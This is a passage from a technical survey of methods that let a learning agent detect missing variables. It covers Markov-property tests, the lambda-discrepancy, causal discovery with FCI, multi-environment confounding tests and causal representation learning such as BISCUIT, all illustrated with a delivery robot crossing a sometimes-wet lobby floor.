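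Shi and colleagues also tried their test on a problem with a hidden state. A tiger is behind one of two doors, and an agent that listens hears it on the correct side 70% of the time. At a significance level of 0.1, the test rejected the Markov property in well over half of the simulations in almost all settings. When they added the tiger's true location to the recorded state, rejections fell to about the rate expected by chance.

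The test detected the tiger less often as the history grew longer, which is a problem for the stopping rule. On the floor that usually keeps its condition, no finite history predicts as well as the whole past, but each extra crossing improves the prediction less. After one success, the outcome of the crossing before it changes the robot's chance of succeeding next by 21 percentage points. After two successes in a row, the outcome before them changes that chance by 10 points, and after three, by 4. The procedure would stop when the remaining effect became too small to detect, so the history length it chose would depend partly on how much data the robot had. The robot would also end up with a list of recent outcomes instead of a variable for wetness.

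### Two value estimates that should agree

Allen, Kirtland and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy*, look for missing information with a quantity that many reinforcement learning agents estimate anyway. This is the value of an observation, meaning the total reward the agent can expect from that point on. A Monte Carlo estimate is the average of the total rewards that actually followed the observation. A one-step estimate combines the next reward with the agent's existing estimate for the next observation:

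V(observation) = average of [reward + γ × V(next observation)]

where γ is a discount on later rewards. The one-step estimate relies on the Markov property, because it assumes that once the agent has made the next observation, how it got there no longer matters. The Monte Carlo estimate doesn't assume this, so a gap between the two suggests that the agent's observations leave something out.

The main example is a T-shaped maze. The agent starts on a blue or a red square with equal probability, walks down a corridor whose squares all look the same, and goes up or down at the end. Up is correct after blue, and down is correct after red. In a simplified version, the reward is 1 for the correct arm and 0 for the wrong one, with no discount. If the agent ignores the colour and goes up two times in three, the Monte Carlo values are 2/3 for blue and 1/3 for red, which are its success rates after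 each colour. The one-step method starts from the junction, which looks the same after either colour and has an average value of ½ × 2/3 + ½ × 1/3 = 1/2. This value passes back along the corridor, so both colours receive 1/2. The two methods' estimates therefore differ by 1/6 for each colour. If the agent remembered the colour, the junction would have a separate value after each one, and the two methods would agree.

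One-step and Monte Carlo estimates are the two ends of a family with a parameter λ between 0 and 1. An n-step estimate adds up n actual rewards before relying on a stored value, and the estimate for a given λ averages these with weights (1 − λ)λⁿ⁻¹. Setting λ to 0 gives the one-step estimate, and Monte Carlo is the limit as λ approaches 1. Allen and colleagues define the λ-discrepancy as

Λ = ‖Q(λ₁) − Q(λ₂)‖

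where Q(λ) lists the estimated value of every combination of observation and action, and the double bars measure the overall size of the difference.

Two theorems describe when the λ-discrepancy, the gap between values computed with different λ, is nonzero. According to the first, if any policy has a nonzero discrepancy, then almost every policy does. In the T-maze, an agent that goes up with probability p has Monte Carlo values of p and 1 − p and one-step values of 1/2, so the gap disappears only when p is exactly 1/2. According to the second, the part of the formula for Q that depends on λ is the same for two different values of λ exactly when each observation can come from only one hidden state. In that case, the discrepancy is zero for every policy, so any gap that an agent measures must come from estimation error.

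The discrepancy can be zero even when the observations are incomplete. Sometimes this happens because the hidden states always occur in fixed proportions, as on a floor without memory, in which case remembering the past wouldn't help. The parity-check problem is more troublesome because the discrepancy is zero even though memory would help. The agent sees two colours in succession and then reaches a junction. Up is correct if the colours match (red then pink, or blue then cyan), and down is correct otherwise. All four combinations are equally likely, so neither colour alone helps predict the reward. Both estimates are zero for every observation under every policy, but an agent that remembered both colours could always choose correctly.

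Allen and colleagues fix this by adding one bit of memory with a randomly chosen updating rule, and almost any rule works. Suppose the bit records whether the first colour was red, the correct choice pays 1, the wrong one costs 1, and the agent again goes up two times in three. When it sees pink after red, the Monte Carlo value is 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. The one-step value is 0, because at the junction the agent can no longer tell whether the second colour was pink or cyan. If the observations had been complete, adding the bit would not have created a gap between the two values.

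The delivery robot needs the same repair. If nothing it observes depends on whether the floor is wet, both methods assign its single observation the same long-run average, and the discrepancy is zero even though the floor stays wet for several crossings. If the robot also observes the outcome of its last crossing, the two methods give different values. One-step reasoning implies a 64% chance of success two crossings after a success, but the true chance is 70%.

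To test the idea on larger problems, Allen and colleagues trained recurrent networks, which carry a memory from one step to the next. Each network produced two value estimates with different values of λ, and was trained both to do well at the task and to reduce the difference between the estimates. The four tasks were Battleship, where the agent has to remember where its earlier shots landed; a version of PacMan with short-range sensors, where it has to keep track of its position and the dots it has eaten; and two sizes of RockSample, where it has to remember which rocks it has sampled. Over 30 runs of each task, these networks learned faster and finished with significantly higher scores than recurrent networks without the extra objective. In the larger RockSample task, the agents without it learned to leave immediately for a reward of 10 and never improved on that.

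On small classic problems, both kinds of network were close to optimal, so the extra objective seems to matter most when the memory is hard to learn. The experiments are better evidence that the discrepancy is useful for training than that it can tell an agent its state is incomplete. The theorems apply only to estimates that have converged. While an agent is still learning, its two estimates may differ just because one is inaccurate.

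### A score for how much history helps

Mysore (2026), in *Prediction-Based Markov Violation Scores for Detecting Non-Markovian Observations in Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a score between 0 and 1, so that an engineer can see how much history matters as well as whether it does. In the first stage, a random forest, which averages many decision trees, predicts the next observation from the current observation and action. In the second stage, two linear regressions try to predict the errors that the forest leaves. One uses only the current observation and action, and the other also uses the two previous ones. The Markov Violation Score is the share of the remaining error that history removes:

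MVS = (error without history − error with history) / error without history

Both errors are mean squared errors on the last 30% of the record, which is held out when fitting the regressions. Negative scores count as zero. If history reduces the error from 10 to 8, the score is 0.2.

Mysore evaluated the score in 960 runs, covering 16 combinations of a simulated task and a learning algorithm, six levels of noise and ten repetitions. The noise was an error in the agent's sensors that carried over from step to step:

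error now = α × previous error + new random error

A higher α makes the errors more persistent, so the score should rise with α. It rose in 7 of the 16 combinations, most clearly in HalfCheetah (a simulated running robot with 17 sensor readings), where the rank correlation between α and the score reached 0.78. The score fell in 8 combinations and showed no clear trend in the remaining one.

Mysore attributes the inverted scores to the forest, which can learn the pattern of the noise along with the behaviour of the environment when a task is simple and its movements are regular. The second stage then has nothing left to find. More persistent noise is easier to learn, so it lowers the score. Mysore expects this mainly in tasks with few sensor readings, but the results only partly fit. The score rose as intended in CartPole, which has 4 readings, and fell for one of the three algorithms in Walker2d,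 which has 17.

Another possible cause is that the noise also became stronger, with about five times the variance at α = 0.9 as at α = 0. This noise is itself Markov, because its next value depends only on its current one. If it drowned out the rest of the observation, history might really have become less useful, and a falling score would be partly correct.

In a separate experiment, Mysore used the score to choose a policy for CartPole, in which an agent balances a pole on a moving cart. The agent normally observes the position of the cart, the angle of the pole, and the speed at which each is changing. The score was zero with all four readings and rose to 0.42 when Mysore hid the two speeds. An ordinary policy then earned 43 points out of 500, but a policy that received the last three observations earned all 500, because changes in position reveal speed. A rule that adds history whenever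 the score is well above zero would have led to the right choice in both cases. So would a rule that always adds history, since the policy with history also earned 500 points when no readings were hidden.

The score was only 0.002 when the speeds were hidden and the agent moved at random. An agent that relied on the score at the start of training would therefore have concluded that nothing was missing. Mysore suggests that the missing speeds matter more under a trained policy because it keeps the pole in a narrow range of positions.

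### What the methods need and what fools them

None of these methods requires a list of possible hidden states, but each has limitations. Shi and colleagues assume that the rules of the environment stay the same and that the agent chooses its actions from its current state by a fixed policy. An agent that is still learning, or that already uses memory, breaks the second assumption. The backward learner's errors may then no longer average zero, so the test has to rely on the forward learner alone. The λ-discrepancy requires good value estimates. The Markov Violation Score takes little computation, but nobody has established its false-alarm rate, and it works on camera images only if another system first reduces them to a few numbers.

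The methods also detect different hidden variables. McCallum's tests and the λ-discrepancy detect only those that affect reward. If a wet floor left marks on the robot's wheels but never made it slip, neither method would detect the wet floor. The other two methods might, if the robot recorded the marks.

Sensor errors can cause false positives in all of these methods to some degree. Suppose the robot's position sensor drifts, reading a few centimetres too far left for an hour and then a few centimetres too far right. Earlier readings then help to predict the next one, so the Markov property fails even though the model already includes every cause of what happens in the lobby. Mysore's 960 runs all used errors of this kind, so they tested whether the score could detect a faulty sensor. The CartPole experiment is the only one in which part of the state was missing.

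Even sensor errors that don't persist from one reading to the next break the Markov property, strictly speaking, because the average of ten noisy readings locates a stationary robot better than the latest reading alone. Delays also break it. If a sensor reports where the robot was a second ago, the robot's last few actions help predict the next report. A sensitive enough test would probably reject the Markov property for almost any physical robot.

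One way to tell a drifting sensor from a hidden cause is to check which of the agent's predictions improve when it uses its history. A hidden cause such as wetness affects whether the robot slips as well as the sensor's readings, while drift affects only the readings. This check is unreliable if the agent acts on the faulty readings, because the drift then affects its rewards too. When Mysore trained agents with noisy sensors, the most persistent noise significantly reduced their reward in 13 of the 16 combinations.

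### Does the hidden information matter for the task?

Since small failures of the Markov property are so common, an agent or its designer also needs to know which ones are worth repairing. Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, studied this in 37 simulated scenarios in which several agents work together and each sees only part of the situation. They considered hidden information relevant if two conditions held. Agents with memory had to earn significantly more than agents without it, after the same amount of training, and the agents with memory had to be using their history. To measure this use, Tessera and colleagues calculated how much an agent's history reveals about its next action once its current observation is known:

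I(history; action | observation)

This conditional mutual information is zero if the history reveals nothing extra. Estimates from limited data can be above zero by chance, so each estimate was compared with one made after shuffling the agent's actions.

By this measure, the agents used their history in all 37 scenarios, but memory raised their reward in only 16. It helped in all 12 simulated combat scenarios and in none of the 16 cooperative kitchen scenarios. An agent may therefore depend on its history without earning more reward from it.

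The comparison can also miss hidden information that matters. In Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own, memory brought no significant gain. Tessera and colleagues attribute this to the learning algorithms, which made poor use of memory in that game. If memory doesn't help, the hidden information may be irrelevant, or the agent may not have learned to use its memory.

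Tessera and colleagues also measured whether one agent's history and current observation helped to predict a teammate's action, beyond what the teammate's own information revealed. They did in 1 of the 5 layouts of the original Overcooked kitchen game, where every agent sees everything, and in 9 of the 11 layouts of the second version, whose designers deliberately hid information. Memory still brought no significant gain in the second version. Agents may have needed information that a teammate had, which they cannot always recover from their own history.

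When memory does help, the agent still has to keep the right part of its history. *UniMem* (2026) compares a written log of events with a set of stored images as memory for robots whose camera view can look the same at different stages of a task. When the robot has to pick up a box and put it down three times, the view does not show how many times it has already done so. The robot can keep count with a log, but has difficulty doing so with a fixed number of stored images. In another task, the robot has to remember which of four plates to choose. It succeeded 20% of the time with only a written log, which is about the rate expected from guessing, and 96% of the time with stored images.

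## How do interventions and changes of environment reveal a hidden cause?

The tests in the previous section look for patterns over time, so they miss wetness if the floor's condition at one crossing is unrelated to its condition at the next. An agent can still detect wetness if it influenced someone's choices in one set of records but not in another. Suppose a human operator drives the delivery robot for a few weeks while the robot records each crossing. The operator can see the floor and drives fast only when it is dry, so 90% of the fast crossings succeed. The robot then takes over and sets its speed by tossing a coin. Half of its fast crossings now happen on a wet floor, and the success rate for fast crossings falls to 60%.

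Both rates average over the same two floor conditions, but with different weights:

P(success | fast) = Σ_f P(success | fast, f) × P(f | fast)

P(success | do(fast)) = Σ_f P(success | fast, f) × P(f)

Here f is the condition of the floor, and do(fast) is the standard notation for an intervention that makes the robot go fast. The upper formula weights each condition by how common it is among the crossings that the operator chose to make fast, and the lower one by how common it is overall. These weights differ only if the choice of speed carries information about the floor. As long as the lobby stayed the same, the robot can infer from the gap between 90% and 60% that something it doesn't record affected both speed and success. A rainy season that began when the robot took over could also explain the gap. Switching at random between the operator and the coin during the same weeks would rule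 this out.

### The casino example

Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, in *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (2015), use an imaginary casino to show that an agent can profit from such a gap without learning what the hidden cause is. Half of the players are drunk, and the lights on the slot machines blink half the time. Sober players go to machine 1 when the lights aren't blinking and to machine 2 when they are, and drunk players do the opposite. Only the casino knows this. Its machines sense whether a player is drunk and adjust the chance of winning:

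| | Sober, no blinking | Sober, blinking | Drunk, no blinking | Drunk, blinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine 1 | 0.10 (natural choice) | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20 (natural choice) |
| Machine 2 | 0.50 | 0.10 (natural choice) | 0.20 (natural choice) | 0.40 |

Players who follow their inclination to machine 1 win (0.10 + 0.20)/2 = 15% of the time, and so do those who follow it to machine 2. The law requires machines to pay out at least 30% of the time. To check this, an inspector picks players at random and sends each to a random machine. Machine 1 then pays out (0.10 + 0.50 + 0.40 + 0.20)/4 = 30% of the time, as does machine 2, so the casino passes the inspection even though its ordinary customers win half as often as the law requires.

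An agent that compares only the machines' average payouts can't win more than 30% of the time on average, because the machines look equally good. It can do better by noticing which machine it is about to choose and playing the other one. If it intends to play machine 1 and switches, it wins 50% of the time when sober and 40% when drunk, for an average of 45%. Switching away from machine 2 gives the same average. Knowing about the drink and the lights wouldn't help it win more often, since switching always leads to the better machine.

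The agent can work out the value of switching before trying it. Half of the players whom the inspector sends to machine 1 would have gone there anyway, and they win 15% of the time. If the others win at rate v, then 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × v = 0.30, so v = 0.45. With more than two machines, this calculation generally isn't possible, and the agent has to experiment separately for each intention. Bareinboim and colleagues state the general rule as choosing the action a that maximises

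E(payout if the agent does a | the agent intends x)

They tested it with Thompson sampling, which picks each machine with the probability that it is the best, given the results so far. Over 1,000 plays, an agent that ignored its intentions won about 150 fewer times than the best possible policy. An agent that used its intention as an input fell short by 11, and one that also knew from the start how often players win when they follow their intentions fell short by about 1. Most of the improvement therefore came from recording the intention.

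This works only if the hidden cause influences the intention. A robot whose planner uses only position, speed and load forms the same intention on wet and dry floors, so second-guessing itself would not help. The method seems more promising for an agent that chooses its actions from raw camera images but predicts their effects with a simpler world model, because its choices may depend on things the model leaves out.

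### Finding a common cause without experiments

Zheng, Verma and colleagues point out in *Causal Discovery in the Era of Agents* (2026) that experiments are often expensive, slow, unethical or impossible. Constraint-based methods instead use the conditional independences in passive data to narrow down the possible causal graphs. In the 1990s, Peter Spirtes and colleagues developed one such method, the Fast Causal Inference (FCI) algorithm, which does not assume that the data include every common cause.

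Four variables are enough to show how it works. Suppose the robot always crosses at the same speed and records whether the yellow sign is out, whether it slips, whether its load is heavy or light, and whether the caretaker's cupboard is unlocked. The sign is in the cupboard, which is unlocked half the time. The caretaker puts the sign out when the floor is wet and the cupboard is unlocked. The floor is wet half the time, and the robot slips at these rates:

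| | Light load | Heavy load |
|---|---|---|
| Dry floor | 0% | 20% |
| Wet floor | 60% | 80% |

FCI starts with a line between every pair of variables and removes a line if the pair is independent, either outright or when some other variables are held fixed. The cupboard is independent of slipping and of the load, and the sign is independent of the load. This leaves the chain cupboard – sign – slip – load.

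The algorithm then looks at each set of three neighbours in the chain. The cupboard and slipping are independent overall, since the robot slips on 40% of crossings whether or not the cupboard is locked. But they are related among crossings without a sign. The robot slips on 10% of these crossings if the cupboard was unlocked, because the missing sign then means that the floor was dry, and on 40% if it was locked, because the floor may have been wet. When two independent variables become related once a third is held fixed, each must either cause the third or share a hidden cause with it. FCI therefore draws arrowheads at the sign from both sides.

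The same reasoning applies to the sign, slipping and the load. The sign and the load are independent overall, but among crossings that end in a slip, the sign is out 50% of the time with a light load and 40% of the time with a heavy one. FCI therefore puts an arrowhead at slipping on both the line from the sign and the line from the load. The line between the sign and slipping now has an arrowhead at each end. An arrowhead means that the variable it points at does not cause the variable at the other end, so neither the sign nor slipping causes the other. Since they are still related, they must have a hidden common cause.

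The robot could not have drawn this conclusion from the sign and the slips alone. The cupboard and the load act as natural experiments, much as the dispatcher's random messages did in the instrumental inequality. The result is incomplete because FCI can't determine whether the cupboard affects the sign or only shares a hidden cause with it, so it marks the cupboard's end of the line as undecided. Zheng and colleagues stress that such a graph represents a class of causal models that fit the same independences.

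FCI relies on the faithfulness assumption, that variables are independent in the data only when the structure of the causal graph makes them so. This rules out effects that cancel exactly. Suppose a heavy load makes the robot harder to steer, which increases slipping, but also slows it down, which reduces slipping by the same amount. Load and slipping would then be independent, and FCI would wrongly remove the line between them. Exact cancellation is unlikely, but a near-cancellation looks the same in a small dataset.

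### Comparing many environments

Robots that work in many buildings can also share their records. Karlsson and Krijthe (2022), in *Detecting Hidden Confounding In Observational Data Using Multiple Environments*, propose a test for hidden confounding that uses data collected without experiments in several environments, such as hospitals or schools. The test assumes that all environments have the same causal graph but different mechanisms, where a mechanism is the probability of a variable given its direct causes. The mechanisms must vary independently, so that, for example, you can't infer how slippery a building's floors are when wet from how it uses its signs.

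The test compares two different cases, i and j, from the same environment. With T for the treatment, Y for the outcome and X for the common causes that the data include, it checks whether

Tⱼ is independent of Yᵢ, given Tᵢ, Xᵢ and Xⱼ

In the lobby, the test is whether a sign at one crossing, j, helps predict a slip at another once the robot knows whether the sign was out at that other crossing. If there is no hidden confounder, the sign at j gives information only about the building's sign habits, which are unrelated to its floors. If there is a confounder, the sign also gives information about how often the building's floor is wet.

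Suppose floors are wet at 80% of crossings in half of the buildings, which are damp, and at 20% in the rest. Caretakers put the sign out at half of the wet crossings and never at dry ones. The robot slips 70% of the time on a wet floor and 10% on a dry one. Among crossings without a sign, it slips 41% of the time if the sign was out at another crossing in the same building, and 27% if it wasn't. Karlsson and Krijthe prove that, under their assumptions, this kind of dependence between the outcome in one case (slipping) and the treatment in another (the sign) appears exactly when there is a hidden confounder, here the wet floor. Environments must differ in how the treatment is assigned or how the hidden variable arises, because identical environments provide no new information.

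Each run of the test uses one pair of cases per environment, so its sample size is the number of environments. To use more of the data, Karlsson and Krijthe repeat the test with fresh pairs and combine the p-values. In simulations, the test detected confounding more often when the confounder was stronger and when there were more environments. They also tried the test on records of twin births in the United States, treating states as environments and simulating the treatments and outcomes. It detected confounding less often as they adjusted for more of the known confounders, partly because the underlying independence test loses power as more variables are held fixed. Once they had adjusted for all of them, the false-alarm rate stayed at the intended 5%.

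The main weakness is the assumption about mechanisms. For example, managers of buildings with polished floors may put out more signs because the floors are slippery. A sign at one crossing would then help predict a slip at another in the same building, even if no hidden variable changed between crossings. This is a false alarm for a researcher who wants to know the effect of signs within each building, but it is useful to an agent looking for missing variables, because floor polish is missing from its model.

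The same applies to a simpler test that Karlsson and Krijthe use for comparison, which checks whether outcomes differ between environments when the treatment is the same. It raised false alarms when the outcome's mechanism varied without confounding. For an agent, however, such variation is also a sign of a missing variable, as in the earlier example of the drier building.

### Newer tests and estimates of strength

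In *Falsification of Unconfoundedness by Testing Independence of Causal Mechanisms*, Karlsson and Krijthe (2025) introduced a test that detected confounding more often than their earlier one, both in simulations and in the twin data. They fit one model that predicts the treatment and another that predicts the outcome in each environment, then test whether the two models' coefficients vary together across environments. A hidden confounder links the coefficients because it biases the outcome model by an amount that depends on how the treatment responds to the confounder. The test needs models of the right form. Its false alarm rate rose above 5% when the models were straight lines but the true relationships were curved.

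Neither test estimates how strong the confounding is. Reddy and Balasubramanian (2024), in *Detecting and Measuring Confounding Using Causal Mechanism Shifts*, propose three measures that do. One of them compares what follows an observed value with what follows a forced value, in both directions:

strength = 1 − exp(−min(D₁, D₂))

D₁ is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between P(slip | sign) and P(slip | do(sign)), and D₂ is the same with sign and slip swapped. If signs caused slips and nothing else linked them, a slip would be equally likely whether the agent observed a sign or placed one, so D₁ and the strength would both be zero. A hidden common cause makes both divergences positive. In the earlier example, 70% of crossings with a sign end in a slip, compared with 40% when someone places the sign at random. Both divergences are about 0.21, and the strength is about 0.19 on a scale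 from 0 to 1.

The other two measures use changes in the hidden variable itself, so nobody has to force a slip. When the hidden variable changes from one environment to the next, the averages of both observed variables shift together.

Reddy and Balasubramanian tested the measures on simulated graphs of 10 to 25 variables, with one environment per variable. The F1 score, which combines the share of flagged pairs that were confounded and the share of confounded pairs that were flagged, ranged from 0.68 to 0.91. The measure that uses forced values missed at most 5% of the confounded pairs, while the other two missed between 8% and 28%. In the 10-variable graphs, about a third of the pairs each measure flagged were not confounded, and more data from each environment barely helped. The measures can give different results for the same pair, and are meant for ranking pairs by how confounded they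 are.

When an agent has both passive and randomised data, it can instead calculate a minimum strength for the hidden confounding. *Hidden yet quantifiable* (De Bartolomeis, Abad and colleagues, 2023) defines strength as Γ, the largest factor by which knowing the hidden variable could change the odds of treatment. For each value of Γ, the passive data imply a range of possible average effects. If the average effect in a randomised trial lies outside that range, the true strength must be greater than that value. The paper argues that this minimum is more useful than a test for any confounding at all, because with enough data such a test would reject a study even if its confounding were negligible.

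The bound can be far too low. In the casino, both machines pay 15% when players choose and 30% when the inspector chooses, so neither machine has an average advantage in either set of data. The method would give a minimum of Γ = 1, meaning no confounding, although the hidden variables completely determine which machine players choose.

Chen, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unobserved Confounders*, try to detect hidden confounders using only passive data from a single environment, because sufficiently varied environments are hard to find. They fit the same flexible regression twice, once normally and once giving more weight to extreme cases, and treat a difference between the fits as a sign of confounding. According to their main theorem, given unlimited data, the fits agree if and only if there is no hidden confounder. This seems too strong. If all relationships are linear and all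 variables are normally distributed, a hidden confounder changes the slope of the regression but not its form, so the fits agree and the confounder goes unnoticed. A regression of the wrong form could also make the fits differ when there is no confounder.

*ConfoundingSHAP* (2026) divides the confounding among covariates already in the data, so it can show which recorded variables matter but not whether one is missing.

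### Agents that choose their own experiments

An agent can also decide for itself which variables to change. In *Curious Causality-Seeking Agents Learn Meta Causal World*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) built an agent for environments whose causal graph seems to change. For example, pushing a door opens it only when it is unlocked. An agent that learns a single graph has to include the arrow from pushing to opening or leave it out, and either choice is sometimes wrong. Their agent learns a separate graph for each "meta state", such as locked or unlocked, without anyone labelling the states.

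A neural network assigns each observation to one of a fixed number of meta states, and another gives the probability of every possible arrow in that state's graph. The agent earns a curiosity reward for going where these probabilities are most uncertain. An arrow with a probability of 0.5 adds one bit to the reward, while one with a probability of 0.99 adds only 0.08. The agent then sets a variable Xᵢ to a new value and measures how much this changes its prediction of another variable Xⱼ:

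Δᵢⱼ = log P(next Xⱼ | state, do(Xᵢ)) − log P(next Xⱼ | state)

The agent raises the probability of an arrow from Xᵢ to Xⱼ if what happens to Xⱼ is more probable under a prediction that takes the intervention into account than under one that ignores it. Zhao and colleagues prove that interventions determine the direction of every arrow if, for each arrow, some intervention changes exactly one of the two variables it connects.

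One test environment has ten objects, each in one of five colours. Changing one object's colour can change others, and which ones change depends on whether one object, the root, is red. In the other environment, a robot arm moves a ball near a box, and the two attract each other only if both are red. With noise in two of the ten objects, the agent predicted 63% of outcomes correctly in one version of the colour task, compared with 58% for the best earlier method. Its average was the highest in all six colour settings, but the lead was often only one or two percentage points, well within the variation between runs. The evidence that intervening helps is mixed, because removing the check by intervention lowered accuracy from 63% to 48% in one setting but slightly raised it in another.

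These experiments also don't involve a fully missing variable. The agent works out the meta state from its current observation, which includes the colours that determine that state. It has to discover that a colour it already sees changes how everything else works. If a door looks the same locked and unlocked, this agent would assign both cases to the same meta state. A delivery robot could use the method if its camera showed the shine of a wet floor, but not if wetness had no effect on its sensor readings.

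### The cost of experiments and the limits of a negative result

Some variables are beyond an agent's direct control. Zhao and colleagues analyse which states an agent can reach by combining its own interventions with the environment's normal behaviour. In their example, the agent can set only one of two switches, and the environment swaps the switches' settings after each step. Starting with both off, the agent turns its switch on, waits for the swap, and turns its switch on again, which leaves both on. Other states may be impossible to reach, and how this affects what an agent can learn is still an open question. The method also sets no limit on interventions, although real experiments take time and can do damage.

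In the lobby, the robot needs about 24 forced fast crossings to distinguish a 60% success rate from the operator's 90% with reasonable confidence, and it will slip in about ten of them. That may be acceptable if a slip means a dropped parcel, but not if the robot could fall on someone. Experimenting on the sign is safer for the robot, but hiding the sign on a wet floor removes a warning that people rely on. Passive comparisons between buildings avoid these risks but require many buildings and stronger assumptions.

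A test that finds nothing is also hard to interpret. In Karlsson and Krijthe's simulations, their 2022 test often misses hidden confounders when there are few environments. They nevertheless argue that if the test does not reject, there is no hidden confounder, because a violation of their assumption about mechanisms can only cause false alarms. Weak confounding is hard to find even with experiments. If the operator only slightly preferred driving fast on dry floors, so that 55% of the fast crossings were on a dry floor, those crossings would succeed 63% of the time. The robot would need about 2,400 forced crossings to distinguish that rate from 60%.

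A missing variable may not be a confounder. Suppose the robot chooses its speed based only on what it records, and the floor's wetness doesn't carry over from one crossing to the next. Wetness then affects whether the robot slips but not how fast it goes. Fast crossings succeed 60% of the time whether the robot chose that speed or was forced to use it, so comparing the two would not reveal the missing variable, however much data the robot had.

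## Can causal representation learning recover variables that nobody listed?

The methods in the previous section mostly start from a list of recorded variables, such as signs, slips and loads. The delivery robot's camera records thousands of pixels, and a wet floor may appear in them as a shine even though nobody listed wetness as a variable. Causal representation learning tries to infer both the variables and the causal graph that connects them from raw data such as images.

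A learned variable can be useful without matching the true one. If one output of the robot's neural network always equals minus twice the depth of water on the floor, the robot can plan just as well with that output as with the depth itself. Researchers therefore call a system's variables identifiable if every model that fits unlimited data perfectly contains the same variables, apart from their order and an invertible rescaling of each one. An output that mixed water depth with the angle of a door would not count as the same variable. It would mislead the robot, because opening the door would seem to change how wet the floor is.

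### Why images alone are not enough

Suppose each image shows how dry the floor is, x, and how far a door is open, y. Both are measured from their averages, and they are independent with standard normal distributions. Now define two mixtures:

a = (x + y)/√2 and b = (x − y)/√2

The variables a and b are also independent with standard normal distributions, and anyone who knows them can calculate x and y. A model that builds its images from a and b therefore fits the data exactly as well as one that uses x and y, however many images the robot collects.

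Learning the variables requires extra information or assumptions. Brehmer, de Haan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Weakly supervised causal representation learning* that pairs of images taken before and after a random intervention are enough under mild assumptions, even if nobody records what the intervention was. In a simulation with a robot arm and three coloured lights, their method recovered all four variables, while the methods they compared it with did not. A real robot would have trouble collecting such pairs, because people walk past and the lighting changes between images.

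*CITRIS* (Lippe, Magliacane and colleagues, 2022) uses ordinary image sequences, in which everything can change at every step. But the method has to be given the variables that each intervention affected, so someone must already have a list of them. It also identifies only the part of each variable that depends on the interventions. *Causal Identifiability from Temporal Intervened Sequences*, a presentation of the same work, calls these parts minimal causal variables.

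### How BISCUIT separates the variables

Lippe, Magliacane and colleagues (2023), in *BISCUIT*, removed the need for a list. Their method receives a sequence of images and a record of the agent's actions, but no information about which variables an action affects. Suppose engineers fit the robot with a floor dryer and a door opener, and at each step it uses one, both or neither. The model gives each variable a hidden switch, which is on when the robot's action affects that variable and off otherwise. For K variables, it assumes

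P(variables now | variables before, action) = ∏ᵢ P(variable i now | variables before, switch i)

The theorem requires that different states always produce different images, so that a single image determines every variable. No unmeasured cause may link the variables, and the variables at one step must be independent of each other given the previous state and the switches. Each variable also needs a distinct interaction pattern, meaning that no switch is a fixed function of another. A dryer that ran whenever the door opened would violate this last condition, as would a variable that the robot never affects, because its switch would always be off.

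This condition determines how many actions the robot needs. With Q actions, a switch has 2^Q possible patterns. Two of these are constant, and the rest form pairs of opposites that carry the same information, which leaves 2^(Q−1) − 1 usable patterns. Four actions are enough for seven variables, provided the switches depend only on the action. An earlier method, iVAE, needs 2K + 1 different settings for K variables, or 15 for seven.

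The theorem also requires the effect of an action to vary enough. Let Δᵢ be the log-probability of variable i's new value with the switch on, minus its log-probability with the switch off. The requirement is met if Δᵢ curves as a function of the new value, as it does when the dryer makes the floor's dryness less variable. Otherwise, Δᵢ must depend on the previous state in a sufficiently different way for each variable, as when a robot arm hits several moving objects and the effect on each depends on that object's own speed and position.

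The on/off switches help to rule out mixtures such as a and b. Suppose the dryer raises the average of x from 0 to 1, the opener does the same for y, and both variables have equal normal noise. The averages are then:

| Action | x | y | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dryer | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Opener | 0 | 1 | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |

An on/off switch can produce the averages of x and y, which take two values each, but not those of a and b, which take three each.

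The general proof considers any learned model that fits the data as well as the true one. Since an image determines both the true variables and the learned ones, each set is an invertible function of the other. Lippe and colleagues then show that every combination of switches produces a different distribution. Suppose that using both tools had exactly the same effect as using neither. Then

P(x | off)/P(x | on) = P(y | on)/P(y | off)

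The left side depends only on x and the right side only on y, so both must equal the same constant. Each distribution sums to 1, so that constant is 1, which means neither tool would have any effect.

The learned model might still distinguish the four cases with the wrong switches. Suppose one learned switch is on when the robot uses exactly one tool, and the other is on when it uses the opener. Let X be the factor by which turning on the switch for x changes the probability of a given value of x, and let Y be the same factor for y. Let A and B be the corresponding factors for the two learned variables. Comparing each action with doing nothing gives

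- dryer: X = A
- opener: Y = A × B
- both: X × Y = B

Substituting the first two equations into the third gives A² × B = B, so A = 1 and X = 1. The dryer would then have no effect, which contradicts the assumptions. With fewer actions, some wrong switches could pass this check, and the proof uses the variation in Δᵢ to rule them out. Once the switches match, the proof shows that each learned variable depends on exactly one true variable.

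In practice, BISCUIT uses a neural network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers, reconstructs the image from them, and learns the switches while predicting the next list. Nobody needs to know the number of variables in advance, because the list can be longer than necessary and the network should leave the extra entries empty.

Lippe and colleagues measured success by R², the share of the variation in a true variable that its matching learned variable explains. In a simulated kitchen with 18 variables, such as whether the microwave is on, BISCUIT averaged 0.96, compared with 0.48 to 0.63 for three earlier methods. It had the most trouble separating a plate from an egg, probably because the agent can pick up only one of them at a time and they can't occupy the same place. In a simulation of a three-fingered robot touching a cube, BISCUIT averaged 0.97, and the earlier methods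 reached at most 0.32. It did well there even though an on/off switch does not fully describe a collision, whose effect depends on the finger's speed and direction.

A simpler test, with one coloured tile per variable, confirmed that four kinds of interaction are enough for six variables and five are enough for nine. The learned switches matched the true ones with an F1 score of 98%.

### Results outside the original tests

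Other tests have been less encouraging. *Causal triplet* (2023), a benchmark in which only some objects can be acted on, found that recent methods still struggled to identify the underlying variables. *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (2025) tested methods on images from a small optical experiment whose inputs the researchers controlled, so they knew the true variables. None of the methods recovered those variables, and most also failed on a simpler, simulated version. The experiment was built to satisfy the methods' core assumptions, so these failures are strong evidence that an agent should not yet trust such methods to complete its list of variables.

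CITRIS and BISCUIT also don't guarantee that a learned variable has the same numerical scale as the quantity it represents. *Intervene, Calibrate, Discover* (2026) adds this calibration, but only for variables that are already known.

### When the images leave something out

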